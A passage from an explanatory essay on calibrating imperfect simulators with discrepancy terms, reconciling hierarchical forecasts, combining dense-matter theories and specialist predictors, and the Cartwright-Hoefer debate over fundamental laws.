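4. Choose priors for the parameters, the discrepancy and the size of the measurement error.
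5. Apply Bayes' rule to get a joint posterior for all of them.
6. Forecast by adding the discrepancy to the simulator's output, averaged over that posterior.

### The simple machine

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about physical parameters*, tested this method on an imaginary machine that turns effort x into work. Its true law is

work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x).

The machine's efficiency, meaning the work it delivers per unit of effort at very low effort, is 0.65. Friction matters more as the effort x rises, so at x = 4 the machine delivers 2.17 units of work instead of the 2.60 it would deliver without friction. The simulator leaves out friction and predicts work = βx, where β is the unknown efficiency.

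The table shows what an analyst would conclude about β without a discrepancy term, according to *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2014). The figure after each ± is the posterior standard deviation.

| Range of effort tested | 11 measurements | 31 measurements | 91 measurements | Unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2 | 0.549 ± 0.063 | 0.656 ± 0.038 | 0.611 ± 0.021 | 0.605 |
| 0.1 to 4 | 0.562 ± 0.029 | 0.570 ± 0.017 | 0.571 ± 0.012 | 0.565 |
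| 2 to 6 | 0.533 ± 0.023 | 0.529 ± 0.011 | 0.528 ± 0.007 | 0.529 |

For efforts between 0.1 and 4, the estimate is three standard deviations from the true efficiency after 11 measurements and more than six after 91, so the extra data make the analyst more confident in a wrong answer. The analyst would also have trouble noticing the problem, because the best straight line is never more than about 0.1 units of work from the true curve in this range, while the uncertainties in the table imply measurement errors of about 0.25 units.

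A wrong value for the efficiency can still give better forecasts. At x = 4, the machine delivers 2.17 units, while the simulator predicts 2.26 with β = 0.565 and 2.60 with the true value. The lower β gives the closer prediction because it makes up for some of the missing friction. This is harmless if β is only a tuning parameter, a number with no meaning outside the simulator. But it will mislead an engineer who wants to know the machine's actual efficiency, perhaps to design another machine.

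The simulator's error also distorts forecasts outside the tested range. O'Hagan gives a second example, in which an object warms up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. The simulator uses the wrong law of cooling. Fitted to 91 early measurements, it predicts a peak temperature of 19.4, but the true peak is 12.2. Fitting it to measurements that cover the peak gives a better estimate of 11.9, but the estimated initial heating rate is then 12.8 instead of the true 10. *Quantifying the predictive consequences of model error with linear subspace analysis*, a paper on models of groundwater and oil reservoirs, also warns that calibrating a simplified model can amplify the bias in its predictions.

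### What a vague discrepancy term achieves

O'Hagan then added a correction, a zero-mean Gaussian process, to the simple machine simulator. Forecasts at x = 1.5, inside the tested range of 0 to 4, became reliable and improved with more data. The posterior for the efficiency became much wider and no longer got worse as data accumulated, but it still missed the true value. At x = 6, more data from the tested range did not help, because the correction fades there and the forecast again relies on the simulator.

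Adding a discrepancy term also widens parameter uncertainty in other applications. In one calibration in *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026), it improved the fit and lowered the estimated measurement error, but left the parameter less certain. The term attributed to model error mismatches that had previously been treated as measurement error.

A discrepancy term can also recover the parameters. *Bayesian Calibration of Imperfect Computer Models using Physics-Informed Priors* (2022) fitted a simple model of blood flow to data simulated from a fuller model with an additional resistance. The larger that resistance was, the less accurate the simple model's estimate of its own resistance parameter became. With a discrepancy term, the posterior represented the uncertainty reasonably well at every setting tested. The priors were built from the model's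 physical equations, so this result doesn't show that a generic Gaussian process would be enough.

### Why can't the data separate the two?

For any value of the parameter, some discrepancy makes the simulator match reality perfectly. The table gives the discrepancy the simple machine would need for three different efficiencies.

| Effort | Work delivered | δ if β = 0.65 | δ if β = 0.57 | δ if β = 0.50 |
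|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 1.18 | −0.12 | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| 3 | 1.70 | −0.25 | −0.01 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 2.17 | −0.43 | −0.11 | +0.17 |

All three versions predict exactly the same work, so no measurement in this range can distinguish them. Statisticians say the parameter and the discrepancy are confounded. Even with unlimited data, we could learn the sum of βx and δ(x) but not how much each contributes.

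The prior therefore determines which values of β are favoured. A Gaussian process centred on zero gives small discrepancies a higher probability than large ones, and the discrepancies are smallest when β is about 0.57. This is why O'Hagan's posterior was wide but still in the wrong place. The real discrepancy is negative at every effort and grows steadily as effort increases, which is rather unlikely under such a prior.

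### Which assumptions recover the efficiency?

Researchers have proposed several ways to remove the confounding. To compare the assumptions behind them, suppose we have unlimited, exact measurements of the simple machine for all efforts from 0 to 4. Each assumption then gives either a single value for the efficiency or a range of values.

| Assumption about the discrepancy | Efficiency |
|---|---|
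| There is none, so the best straight line gives the efficiency | 0.566 |
| It is orthogonal to the effect of changing β | 0.566 |
| It averages zero over the whole range | 0.575 |
| It averages zero for efforts below 0.5 | 0.639 |
| It is proportional to the square of the effort | 0.642 |
| Friction removes between 0% and 20% of the ideal work | 0.650 to 0.677 |

The orthogonality constraint, which Matthew Plumlee proposed in 2017, rules out any discrepancy that could produce the same effect as a change in the parameter. For the simple machine, this means that x × δ(x) must average zero over the tested range. The only possible parameter value is then the slope of the best-fitting line. This is a sensible way to define a tuning parameter, but it can't recover a physical parameter whose effect resembles that of the missing friction.

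Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, divide the mismatch into an intrinsic part, which would remain at the true parameter value, and a part caused by using the wrong value. They prove that the data can determine the parameter if the analyst fixes the average of the intrinsic part in advance. Their default average is zero, which gives an estimate of 0.575 here. The correct average, −0.15, would give exactly 0.65, but the analyst would need to know a great deal about the friction to choose it. Li and Xiong also let the analyst assume a zero average over only the region where the simulator should be most accurate. For a machine with little friction at low effort, this brings the estimate to 0.639.

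Using the last assumption in the table resembles history matching. *Systematic structural discrepancy assessment for computer models* (Goldstein, Vernon and Cumming, 2025) describes this method as keeping every parameter value that reproduces the observations acceptably well once all the uncertainties are included. At very low effort, the machine delivers 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, and friction can't add work, so β is at least 0.65. At x = 4 it delivers 0.542. If friction takes at most 20% of the work, β is at most 0.542/0.8 = 0.677. The analyst can find this range with only a rough idea of the friction, provided that idea is correct.

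O'Hagan used similar knowledge, requiring the discrepancy and its slope to be zero at zero effort, and the discrepancy to be falling at efforts of 0.5 and 1.5. He concluded that better prior knowledge of the discrepancy improves the chance of finding the right parameter, and that extrapolation needs even more such knowledge.

The assumption that friction grows with the square of the effort shows why. At x = 6 it predicts 2.94 units of work, close to the true 3.00, whereas the best straight line predicts 3.40. But at x = 20 it predicts 2.7 units when the true value is 6.5, so an approximation good enough to estimate the efficiency can still be useless far from the data.

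In modular fitting, the analyst fits the emulator to the simulator runs first and then keeps it fixed, so that the real measurements can't distort it. *Elastic Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Model Calibration* (Tucker, Collins and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach and cites earlier work in which it gave more robust parameter estimates. The paper adds that the analyst must still constrain either the parameters or the discrepancy beforehand. But *Discrepancy Modeling with Intermediate Variables* (2026) warns that fitting the emulator and the discrepancy separately can bias predictions and prevents a full account of their uncertainty.

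*Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation* (Jingyi Li and Xiong, 2026) adds a term for errors that don't grow in proportion to the error in the parameter. When applied to the multilayer mirrors used in extreme ultraviolet lithography, a process for making computer chips, the method accurately predicted how the mirrors respond at temperatures far above those in the data, and did much better than existing methods. But the analyst still has to fix the average intrinsic discrepancy in advance. The method extrapolates well when that assumption is good and the simulator's physics still holds at the new temperatures.

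### Is a discrepancy term needed at all?

A discrepancy term makes the parameters less certain, so an analyst may prefer to leave it out when the simulator is good enough. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding one if the residuals, the differences between the data and the calibrated simulator, form a smooth or correlated pattern. The simple machine's residuals do, being positive at low effort and negative at high effort. But with only 11 measurements, noise would probably hide the pattern, even though the estimated efficiency would already be three standard deviations too low. A clean residual plot is therefore better evidence that forecasts in the tested range are accurate than that the parameter is.

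Soleimani, Barbillon and colleagues (2026), in *Computer code validation via mixture model estimation*, use the calibration itself to decide whether the simulator needs a discrepancy term. They treat each measurement as coming either from the simulator alone or from the simulator plus that term, and estimate the share that comes from each. A share near 1 for the simulator alone means the term is unnecessary. The method can also show where the term is needed, which might be only at high effort.

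The share doesn't always settle near 0 or 1, because the version with a discrepancy is almost the same as the simpler one when the discrepancy is close to zero. Soleimani and colleagues also tried Plumlee's orthogonality constraint, and it changed their results very little. Their prior assumes that a discrepancy is typically larger than the measurement error. The method may therefore have trouble detecting a fault that the fitted parameter has mostly absorbed, as in the simple machine.

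### Testing the simulator against itself

An analyst can estimate some of a simulator's error without measuring the real system. Goldstein and colleagues call this part internal discrepancy and distinguish it from external discrepancy, which experiments on the simulator can't reveal. To estimate internal discrepancy, the analyst reruns the simulator with changes such as a finer grid, random noise added at each step, or parameters that vary over time instead of staying fixed. The average change in the output estimates the bias, and the spread of the changes estimates the uncertainty. Both can differ between parameter values, so the analyst may need to require a closer match to the data for some values than for others.

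External discrepancy includes processes that the simulator omits. For example, if an engineer simulated rubber with bond-based peridynamics, refining the grid would reveal almost no internal discrepancy, although the method's fixed Poisson's ratio is far from rubber's. Goldstein and colleagues represent external discrepancy by a further error term and, if needed, a scaling of the output. The size of both has to come from judgement or real data.

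### When the fine simulator is the standard

Multi-fidelity models combine a few runs of an expensive simulator with many runs of a cheap one. In a common form,

fine output = ρ × coarse output + correction.

The analyst runs both simulators at some of the same settings, estimates ρ and the correction, and then uses runs of the coarse simulator to predict what the fine one would give at other settings. Tucker and colleagues call this "mapping". They also test "fusion", which represents both simulators' outputs with one shared set of basic curves.

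One application is a simulation of tin under a powerful shock. The results stop changing noticeably once the mesh is refined to about one micron, but a ten-micron mesh runs 25 times faster, so 150 coarse runs take as much computing time as six fine ones. In a separate artificial test with 150 coarse runs and 20 fine ones, both strategies predicted at least as well as an emulator built from the fine runs alone. They also gave narrower posteriors for the parameters, and fusion came closest to the true values.

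This makes sense for the tin, because the two versions solve the same equations and the finer mesh solves them more accurately. But anyone who uses a multi-fidelity model is assuming that the fine simulator is closer to reality, because the method doesn't test this. *Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (Smyl, 2025) describes a related method that defines a coarse model's error as the fine output minus the coarse output. Under that definition the fine model has no error unless the analyst adds a separate discrepancy term for it.

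If the fine simulator is less accurate than the coarse one, correcting toward it makes a good forecast worse. In the factory, a multi-fidelity model would subtract seven points from the maintenance log's correct forecast of 37%, and more runs would only narrow its uncertainty around the bench tests' 30%. But for a machine that is visibly new, the same procedure would replace 37% with 10%, which is closer to the true 19%.

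This is a practical risk in river forecasting. Distributed models seldom improved on the lumped benchmark's estimate of storm runoff, so correcting the lumped forecasts towards them would usually have made that estimate worse. Adjusting a climate emulator to match a model that warms too fast would likewise make the emulator's estimates worse.

Real measurements can in turn correct the fine simulator through Kennedy and O'Hagan's discrepancy term. For the factory, fleet records would show a discrepancy of seven points, but not how it divides between new and worn machines.

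## How can predictions made at different levels be combined?

Model averaging and stacking give each model a single weight and use it for every question. A forecaster often knows more, such as that the parts of a total must add up to it, how a theory's estimated error varies with the conditions, or that a model applies only to certain cases. Each kind of knowledge leads to a different way of combining forecasts.

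### Making the parts add up

Suppose a tourist board forecasts that 100,000 people will visit a country next month, while regional offices forecast 60,000 for the north and 55,000 for the south. The regional figures add up to 115,000, so the three forecasts can't all be right. Forecasters call a set of forecasts coherent if the parts add up to the total, and reconciliation is the adjustment that makes the set coherent.

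The simplest methods use forecasts from only one level. Bottom-up forecasting keeps the regional figures and raises the total to 115 (in thousands). Top-down forecasting keeps the total and divides it between the regions, perhaps in proportion, into 52 and 48. *Forecast Reconciliation in R* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) points out that such methods may leave out valuable information from the other levels.

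To use both levels, we need to know how reliable each forecast is. Suppose the errors are independent and unbiased, with a variance of 25 for the total and 50 for each region. The sum of the regions then has a variance of 100. This gives us two estimates of the total, which we weight by their precision, meaning one divided by the variance:

total = (100/25 + 115/100) / (1/25 + 1/100) = 103.

The two regional predictions must fall by a combined 12. They are equally uncertain, so each falls by 6, to 54 and 49. The variance of the predicted total falls from 25 to 20, and the variance of each regional prediction falls from 50 to 30.

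The mismatch of 15 has a variance of 25 + 50 + 50 = 125, and each forecast absorbs a share of the mismatch equal to its share of this variance. For many series with correlated errors, the rule becomes

reconciled forecasts = y − WAᵀ(AWAᵀ)⁻¹Ay.

Here y is the list of original forecasts, and the matrix A turns them into a list of mismatches, Ay. W is the covariance matrix of the forecast errors, which records their variances and how they vary together. The formula projects the forecasts onto the set of coherent ones. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman introduced this method in 2019 and called it minimum trace, because it minimises the sum of the variances of the reconciled forecasts' errors. If the two regional errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because both offices overlooked a rise in air fares, the sum of the regional forecasts would be less reliable, so the reconciled total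 would be 102.1 instead of 103.

We can also get these numbers from probability theory. We treat the three forecasts as a joint distribution that ignores the adding-up rule, then condition on the rule, which keeps only the combinations that add up. According to *Modeling uncertainty in the covariance matrix for probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (Carrara, Azzimonti and colleagues, 2025), the result is the same as minimum trace if the joint distribution is Gaussian. For most other distributions, forecasters have to approximate the result by sampling.

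### When does reconciliation help?

One adjustment is guaranteed to reduce the total squared error even if we know nothing about the individual errors. If we ignore the variances and move each of the three forecasts by 5, to get 105, 55 and 50, the sum of the squared errors falls by exactly 75, whatever the true numbers are. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the adjustment is at right angles to the set of coherent forecasts, and the true numbers lie in that set. Nespoli, Biswas and Medici (2025), in *Geometry of nonlinear forecast reconciliation*, credit the general result to Panagiotelis and colleagues.

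The guarantee covers only the sum of the squared errors, so an individual forecast can get worse. If the true total is 100 and its parts are 60 and 40, the sum of squared errors falls from 225 to 150, but the forecast of the total, which had been exactly right, is now wrong by 5.

Minimum trace has a different guarantee, which holds on average over many forecasts. If the original forecasts are unbiased and W is correct, the reconciled forecasts have the smallest expected squared error of any that the method could produce, and do no worse than the originals. Nugteren, Abolghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting*, warn that forecasts at some levels can still get worse in practice. Suppose the regional forecasts have a variance of 200 each, but we still use 50 in the formula. The variance of the total forecast then rises from 25 to 32, although the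 sum of the three variances falls from 425 to 248.

W is hard to estimate because a hierarchy of 100 series has 5,050 variances and covariances. Carrara and colleagues show that treating the estimate as exact makes the prediction intervals too narrow. The Gaussian formula also gives the same variance however large the mismatch is. If the regional forecasts had added up to 160, the reconciled total would still have a variance of 20, even though a mismatch of 60 is more than five standard deviations and suggests that the assumed variances are wrong.

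Carrara and colleagues treat W as uncertain and update a prior for it with past forecast errors. Their prediction intervals widen as the mismatch between levels grows. On three tourism datasets, this method consistently improved the intervals and left the central forecasts about as accurate as before. Nugteren and colleagues instead penalise mismatches while fitting the models, so the forecasts nearly add up, though not necessarily exactly. They report better accuracy on simulated data and on Australian domestic tourism.

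The other condition, unbiased forecasts, can fail too. Comiskey (2026), in *Coherent Hierarchical Forecasting for Proportion and Discrete Time Series*, argues that it is likely to fail for counts and proportions because no unbiased estimator of a non-negative quantity exists. That reason is too strong, since the average of a sample of counts is an unbiased estimate of the mean. But reconciliation can push a forecast below its lower limit. If the forecast for the south had been 2 with a variance of 50, a downward adjustment of 6 would give a negative number of visitors. Comiskey also points out that reconciliation can spoil a well-calibrated forecast distribution.

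The Pythagorean guarantee also depends on the levels being linked by a sum. The number of unemployed people, for example, is the unemployment rate times the size of the labour force, and forecasts that satisfy this rule lie on a curved surface. Nespoli and colleagues show that moving a forecast to the nearest point on such a surface is guaranteed to reduce the error only if the surface bends away from the forecast. Suppose the truth lies on a circle. Moving a forecast from outside the circle to the nearest point on it always reduces the error. But if the forecast is just to the right of the centre, the nearest point is on the far right. If the truth is on the far left, the move almost doubles the error.

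### Is coherence enough?

Many sets of numbers add up to the same total. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) gives an example with two stores, whose expected demands are 40 and 60 units, with variances of 400 and 100. Management sets the total at 85. Each unit of unmet demand costs 9 at the first store and 1.5 at the second, and each unsold unit costs 1 at either. The table shows five ways to divide the 85 units between the stores, and the average cost if the stores stocked those amounts.

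| How the figures reach 85 | Store 1 | Store 2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected demand, given that total demand is 85 | 27.5 | 57.5 | 147.0 |
| Adjust the forecasts in proportion to their variances | 28.0 | 57.0 | 144.3 |
| Adjust both forecasts equally | 32.5 | 52.5 | 123.2 |
| Divide the total evenly | 42.5 | 42.5 | 96.9 |
| Choose the stock levels with the lowest expected cost | 51.1 | 33.9 | 91.1 |

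The forecast for the first store falls furthest because it is the least certain, but that uncertainty is also a reason to stock more there, since shortages are so expensive. Someone deciding how much to stock therefore needs the whole distribution of demand and the costs, not just two expected values that add up to the total. This doesn't make minimum trace a worse way to forecast demand.

Other summaries of a coherent forecast need not add up. For the reconciled visitor forecasts, the regions' 95th percentiles are about 63 and 58, which sum to 121. The 95th percentile of the total is only 110, because both regions are unlikely to have an exceptionally good month together. When Hu and Kang calculated a national 95th percentile both ways from Australian tourism data, the median gap was 1.6 times the width of the national 90% interval. Forcing the percentiles to add up can therefore make a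 good forecast much worse.

### Joining two theories of dense matter

Reconciliation combines forecasts that apply at the same time, but physicists who study neutron stars have two theories that they can use only at different densities. The effective theory of protons, neutrons and pions works up to about twice the density of an atomic nucleus. The theory of quarks holds at every density, but physicists can calculate with it here only above roughly 20 or 40 times nuclear density. The centre of a heavy neutron star, at perhaps six to eight times nuclear density, lies between these two ranges.

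In *Microscopic constraints for the equation of state and structure of neutron stars*, Semposki, Drischler and colleagues (2026) combine the two theories' predictions using a Gaussian process, the kind of probability distribution over functions that Kennedy and O'Hagan used for a simulator's discrepancy. They place a Gaussian process prior on the true pressure as a function of density. They treat each theory's prediction as that pressure plus an error, whose size they estimate from the terms the theory neglects.

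The formula for a single calculation shows how this works. Suppose the prior for the pressure has a mean of zero and a variance of s², and a theory predicts a pressure y at one density with an error variance of v. If the true pressure at another density has a correlation of r with the pressure at the first, then

expected pressure there = r × y × s²/(s² + v),

variance there = s² × [1 − r² × s²/(s² + v)].

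A theory with a large stated error has little influence on the combined prediction. If a theory's stated error is too small, that prediction will be too confident.

In the main version, the correlation depends on the ratio of the two densities. It is about 5% between 2 and 20 times nuclear density, and 47% between either of those densities and 6.3 times nuclear density, their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. If we knew the pressure exactly at the two edges and nowhere else, the standard deviation at the midpoint would still be 76% of its value without any theory. Calculations at several densities on each side reduce the standard deviation further because they show how the pressure changes with density.

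The combined model predicts neutron stars with radii of about 10 to 13 kilometres. Its uncertainty range is consistent with X-ray and gravitational-wave observations and includes stars of more than two solar masses, but Semposki and colleagues say it does not significantly constrain the radius.

These predictions depend heavily on the prior. Semposki and colleagues limited how far correlations could extend, and the best fit was at the upper limit. Without that limit, the correlation across the gap would be about ten times as large. The quark theory's small error bars would then reduce the uncertainty at densities where only the nucleon theory applies, an effect they call unphysical.

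They also tried three priors that allow less smooth curves. These made the uncertainty in the gap much larger, and for two of the priors it included pressures that fall as density rises, which would make the matter unstable. To prevent this, they centred the priors on a smooth curve drawn across the gap. All three priors then gave the same average pressure there, because there were no data in the gap to move the average away from the curve.

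Another version changes gradually from one theory's pattern of correlations to the other's around an adjustable density. Without data in the gap, the prior alone determines where the change happens. Semposki and colleagues therefore added a possible constraint from collisions of heavy nuclei, at 2.5 times nuclear density. This raised the mass of the heaviest star on the average curve from about 1.6 to 1.7 solar masses, and the radii from about 10 to 12 kilometres. They then added two invented data points, at about four and five times nuclear density. With all three points, trusting the nucleon theory up to 2 times nuclear density instead of 1.1 made almost no difference.

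The invented points show that a few good measurements could make the prior much less important, but they aren't evidence of what is inside a neutron star. Until physicists have those measurements, the error bar in the gap mostly reflects how smoothly they expect the pressure to change. A sudden transition from nucleons to quarks would need a different prior, which Semposki and colleagues leave to future work.

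### Models that abstain

A forecaster who soon learns the outcomes can combine models without trusting their error estimates. *Using and combining predictors that specialize* (1997), by Yoav Freund, Robert Schapire, Yoram Singer and Manfred Warmuth, gives a method for models that forecast only some cases. It calls such a model a specialist, which is "awake" when it makes a forecast and "asleep" otherwise.

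1. Give each model a starting weight, with all the weights adding up to one.
2. For each case, average the forecasts of the models that are awake, in proportion to their weights.
3. When the outcome is known, multiply the weight of each awake model by the probability it gave to that outcome, divided by the probability the average gave to it.
4. Leave the weights of the sleeping models unchanged.

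Suppose a forecast based on the factory's maintenance log gives every machine a 37% chance of breaking, while the bench model covers only machines that somebody has inspected. Both start with a weight of 0.5. The bench model gives the first visibly new machine a 10% chance of breaking, so the weighted average is 23.5%. The machine survives. The bench model gave survival a probability of 90% and the average gave it 76.5%, so the bench model's weight rises to 0.5 × 0.9/0.765 = 0.59. The next machine has not been inspected, so the log-based forecast is the only one available and neither weight changes.

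Abstaining outside its domain of validity protects a model from losing weight inside it. After 100 new machines, of which 19 break, the weights favour the bench model by 56 to 1, however many uninspected machines the log has also forecast. Suppose the bench model also had to forecast uninspected machines and gave each a 30% chance of breaking. If 370 out of 1,000 broke, the weights based on both groups of machines would favour the log by about 1,300 to 1. The manager would then use the log's 37% even for new machines, where the bench model is better.

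The method also limits how much worse the average can do than any model over the cases in which that model was awake. If a forecast's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, the average's total loss over those cases exceeds the model's by at most ln(1/p), where p is the model's starting weight. Each time the model is awake, the method multiplies its weight by the ratio in step 3. No weight can exceed one, so the product of these ratios can't exceed 1/p, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

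This holds for any sequence of outcomes. With ten models and equal starting weights, the combined forecast can lose at most ln 10, or about 2.3, relative to any one of them. That is negligible over 1,000 forecasts but could matter over five.

A similar bound applies when different models cover different cases. If 30 models start with equal weights and exactly one of a certain three is awake in each case, the average's total loss exceeds the combined loss of those three by at most 3 × ln(30/3), or about 6.9. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) uses the method to add new models, treating each as asleep until it becomes available.

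The guarantee is only relative to the models, so the average can still be far from the truth. After those 100 new machines, the average forecast for a new machine is 10.5%, close to the bench model's 10%, although the real rate is 19%. Freund and colleagues also give a version for squared errors, which is measured against the best fixed mixture of the models' forecasts. As we saw with model averaging, a fixed mixture of the log and the bench model can give the true 19% for new machines.

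Someone also has to decide when each model should be used. That is easy for the inspected machines but harder for the weather. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre, 2025) combined eleven temperature forecasts for 33 weather stations. Four of the forecasts were deliberately made too cold or too warm on average. These can be the most accurate during a cold spell or heat wave that the other models miss, but ordinary weighting soon gives them almost no weight.

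Pfitzner and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict when to wake the four biased forecasts. This gave a smaller typical error and fewer large errors than the same weighting method without sleeping. Their guarantee now depends on whether the model wakes the forecasts at the right times. If it wakes a cold forecast on an ordinary day, the combined forecast may get worse.

### What each method needs

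Minimum trace needs a known link between the levels and a good estimate of the errors. Past outcomes can provide that estimate, so the tourist board can reconcile its forecasts before next month's figures arrive. The board's link is certain because the regions add up to the total by definition. A link such as the bridge law between temperature and molecular motion is less certain, and if it is wrong, reconciliation will change correct forecasts to fit a false rule.

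For dense matter, the two theories predict the same quantity, so translating between them is not the main difficulty. Physicists can't directly test the predictions on matter from the centre of a neutron star in a laboratory, so the method depends on realistic error estimates. Abstaining models would be of little use there because their weights change only when outcomes are observed.

Where outcomes arrive often, combining models that can abstain requires the least prior knowledge. Each model's weight depends on its record, so an overconfident model loses weight when its forecasts fail. A national weather service could use this method to combine several rainfall forecasts for each region and for the whole country, then reconcile the results so that the regional volumes add up to the national total. But when a model makes forecasts under conditions that are new to it, its weight still comes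 from its record under the old conditions, and only new outcomes can correct it.

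## Is the finer law always right in principle?

Statistical methods can combine two models without settling which is correct. Many physicists and philosophers think a few basic laws of physics hold exactly, everywhere and at all times, so any law about gases or rivers that really conflicts with them must be false. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright calls this view "fundamentalism". She thinks we may instead live in a "dappled world", where different laws hold in different patches and some events may fall under no law at all.

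Carl Hoefer (2008), in *For Fundamentalism*, accepts the fundamentalist label and takes his main evidence from gravity and hydrogen. Gravity acts on everything that has mass or energy, and nothing can shield an object from it. Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, gives hydrogen's one electron energies of −13.6/n² electronvolts, where n is 1, 2, 3 and so on. An electron that drops from the third level to the second releases 1.89 electronvolts as light with a wavelength of about 656 nanometres, the red line in hydrogen's spectrum. Physicists get this result by solving the equation, without adjusting a model to fit. Hoefer adds that we couldn't replace the equation with talk of causes, because the attraction between opposite charges would lead us to expect the electron to crash into the proton.

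The red line is a cluster of lines about 0.02 nanometres wide, which the simple equation doesn't predict because it leaves out relativity. This isn't a problem for Hoefer, who regards quantum mechanics and general relativity as approximations and defends the exact laws that he expects to replace them. So fundamentalism doesn't imply that the finer of two present-day theories is always right when they conflict. For example, classical mechanics gave the wrong specific heats for air, even though it was the finer theory.

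### The banknote in the square

Cartwright made her case in *Fundamentalism vs. the Patchwork of Laws* (1994) and in her 1999 book *The Dappled World*. Her best-known example, borrowed from the philosopher Otto Neurath, is a thousand-mark banknote that the wind blows about a city square. A note dropped from 20 metres in a vacuum would land directly below after two seconds, but in the wind it might flutter for 20 seconds and land on the far side of the square.

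The obvious explanation is that the air also pushes the note, and that Newton's second law, F = ma, holds once we include that push. Cartwright's argument against this, which draws on her later paper *Against 'The System'*, is roughly as follows.

1. F = ma yields a prediction only after somebody has written down the force F.
2. Physicists may write down a force only when a more concrete description fits the system, such as "two masses a distance r apart" or "two charges a distance r apart". Cartwright calls the rules that permit this bridge principles. (They give content to the terms of one theory, whereas the bridge laws discussed earlier connect two theories.)
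3. The successes that support F = ma all come from systems that fit such descriptions, either by nature, like the planets, or because somebody built and shielded them.
4. No bridge principle covers wind on a floppy piece of paper, so nobody has a proper mechanical model of the note.
5. When all the successes of a law lie inside a clear boundary, and the boundary might matter, we shouldn't assume that the law holds outside it without a strong reason.
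6. We therefore have good evidence for F = ma where its models fit, but not for the note.

A physicist could film the note and calculate the force from its motion. If the note weighs one gram and swerves sideways at 5 metres per second squared, the sideways force must be 0.005 newtons. But this calculation assumes F = ma, so it can't be evidence for that law. We would need to derive the same 0.005 newtons from the motion of the air to test it.

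Cartwright would describe the situation in terms of capacities, stable powers to produce an effect. The Earth attracts the note because of its mass, in the square as much as in the laboratory. She doubts that some law always fixes the outcome when several capacities act together. Peter Lipton, in *The Reach of the Law*, calls this doubt "anomalous dappling" and distinguishes it from the milder idea that different laws cover different regions. Only anomalous dappling conflicts with the claim that everything happens according to some law.

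### Does a law need a model everywhere?

Hoefer's main reply is that Cartwright asks for too much. Nobody can write down the quantum-mechanical description of the petrol exploding in a car engine, let alone solve the equation for it. If that were a reason to doubt that the equation holds in the engine, a fundamentalist would have to derive chemistry, meteorology and everything else from physics before believing in any universal law. Fundamentalists can accept that we can't do these derivations and still believe that the law holds for the atoms.

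Cartwright says she asks only for crosswise reduction, which extends a law from the laboratory to the world outside, and not for downward reduction, which derives the behaviour of a whole from its parts. Hoefer answers that for an engine or a banknote, crosswise reduction would in practice require downward reduction. In 2003 the philosopher Stéphanie Ruphy also disputed Cartwright's case against crosswise reduction.

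Hoefer's positive argument is that the same few kinds of particle make up matter inside and outside the laboratory, so if an equation governs a hydrogen atom in a measuring instrument, the simplest assumption is that it also governs one in a living room. He adds that scientists have often replaced loose causal descriptions, such as those of how light bends in glass, with mathematical laws, and that he knows of no good examples of the reverse.

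Lipton points out that shielding is a matter of degree, since no laboratory completely removes gravity, dust, friction and noise. If laws stopped holding whenever several influences acted together, they would fail in the laboratory too, and the whole world would be lawless instead of dappled. Cartwright answers in *Reply* that the laws are approximately right where the disturbances are small. That is reasonable, but it makes it harder to say where a law stops applying.

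Cartwright takes the disunity of science as a sign of disunity in the world. Michael Strevens replies that a fundamentalist can explain it equally well, and would expect it to remain even if science were complete. This seems right, because people with limited time and computers would build separate models for separate problems whatever the basic laws were like. Complicated motion isn't a sign of missing laws either, since a simple law can produce it. *Reduction to the Fundamental*, a teaching chapter from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a double pendulum, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the lower end moves erratically.

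Dan McArthur objected in 2006 to the open-ended capacities themselves. He would replace them with an account of properties taken from structural realism, the view that the equations of successful theories capture the structure of the world even if we are wrong about what has that structure. He argues that such properties leave room for fundamental laws and explain why the theories scientists use vary so much from one domain to another.

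### What Cartwright concedes

In her response to Hoefer, Cartwright agrees that a law can hold in cases where nobody has shown that it does. In her view, a theory holds, roughly, wherever its own concepts can correctly describe everything relevant to the outcome, inside or outside the laboratory. But she doesn't accept that a hydrogen atom is the same everywhere, because different things act on it in different places. Schrödinger's equation is true of a hydrogen atom in a living room only if quantum mechanics can represent everything that acts on it there, and she doubts that it can. The strict rules for applying the concepts of physics make its predictions precise, but she thinks they may also limit where physics applies.

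In *Reply*, she also concedes that there is good evidence that forces add as vectors, so that two forces on the same object combine in a lawful way. She leaves open whether every cause of motion is a force. She also writes that the evidence is not compelling either way, though her *Introduction* to the same exchange names anomalous dappling as her book's central thesis.

Lipton gives a good reason for this caution. Our failure to model the note is strong evidence of a dappled world only if we would probably have succeeded in a lawful one. Suppose the chance of failure was 95% in a lawful world and 100% in a dappled one. Someone who started at even odds would then give the dappled world a probability of only about 51%. Lipton thinks our successes are similarly weak evidence for fundamentalism, since a dappled world might contain the tidy regions that we have managed to model.

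Hoefer also concedes that if today's theories were the best physics would ever produce, he would have to accept Cartwright's view as the more accurate one.

### What do effective theories add?

The question is now whether anything that physics can't represent acts on the note. Effective field theories are relevant because they come with an estimate of the energy at which they fail. Sean Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, applies this to the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model with general relativity. Physicists have tested it at all the energies that matter in biology, chemistry and technology. Carroll concludes that we can be confident in it throughout that range, and therefore that we already know the laws underlying everyday life.

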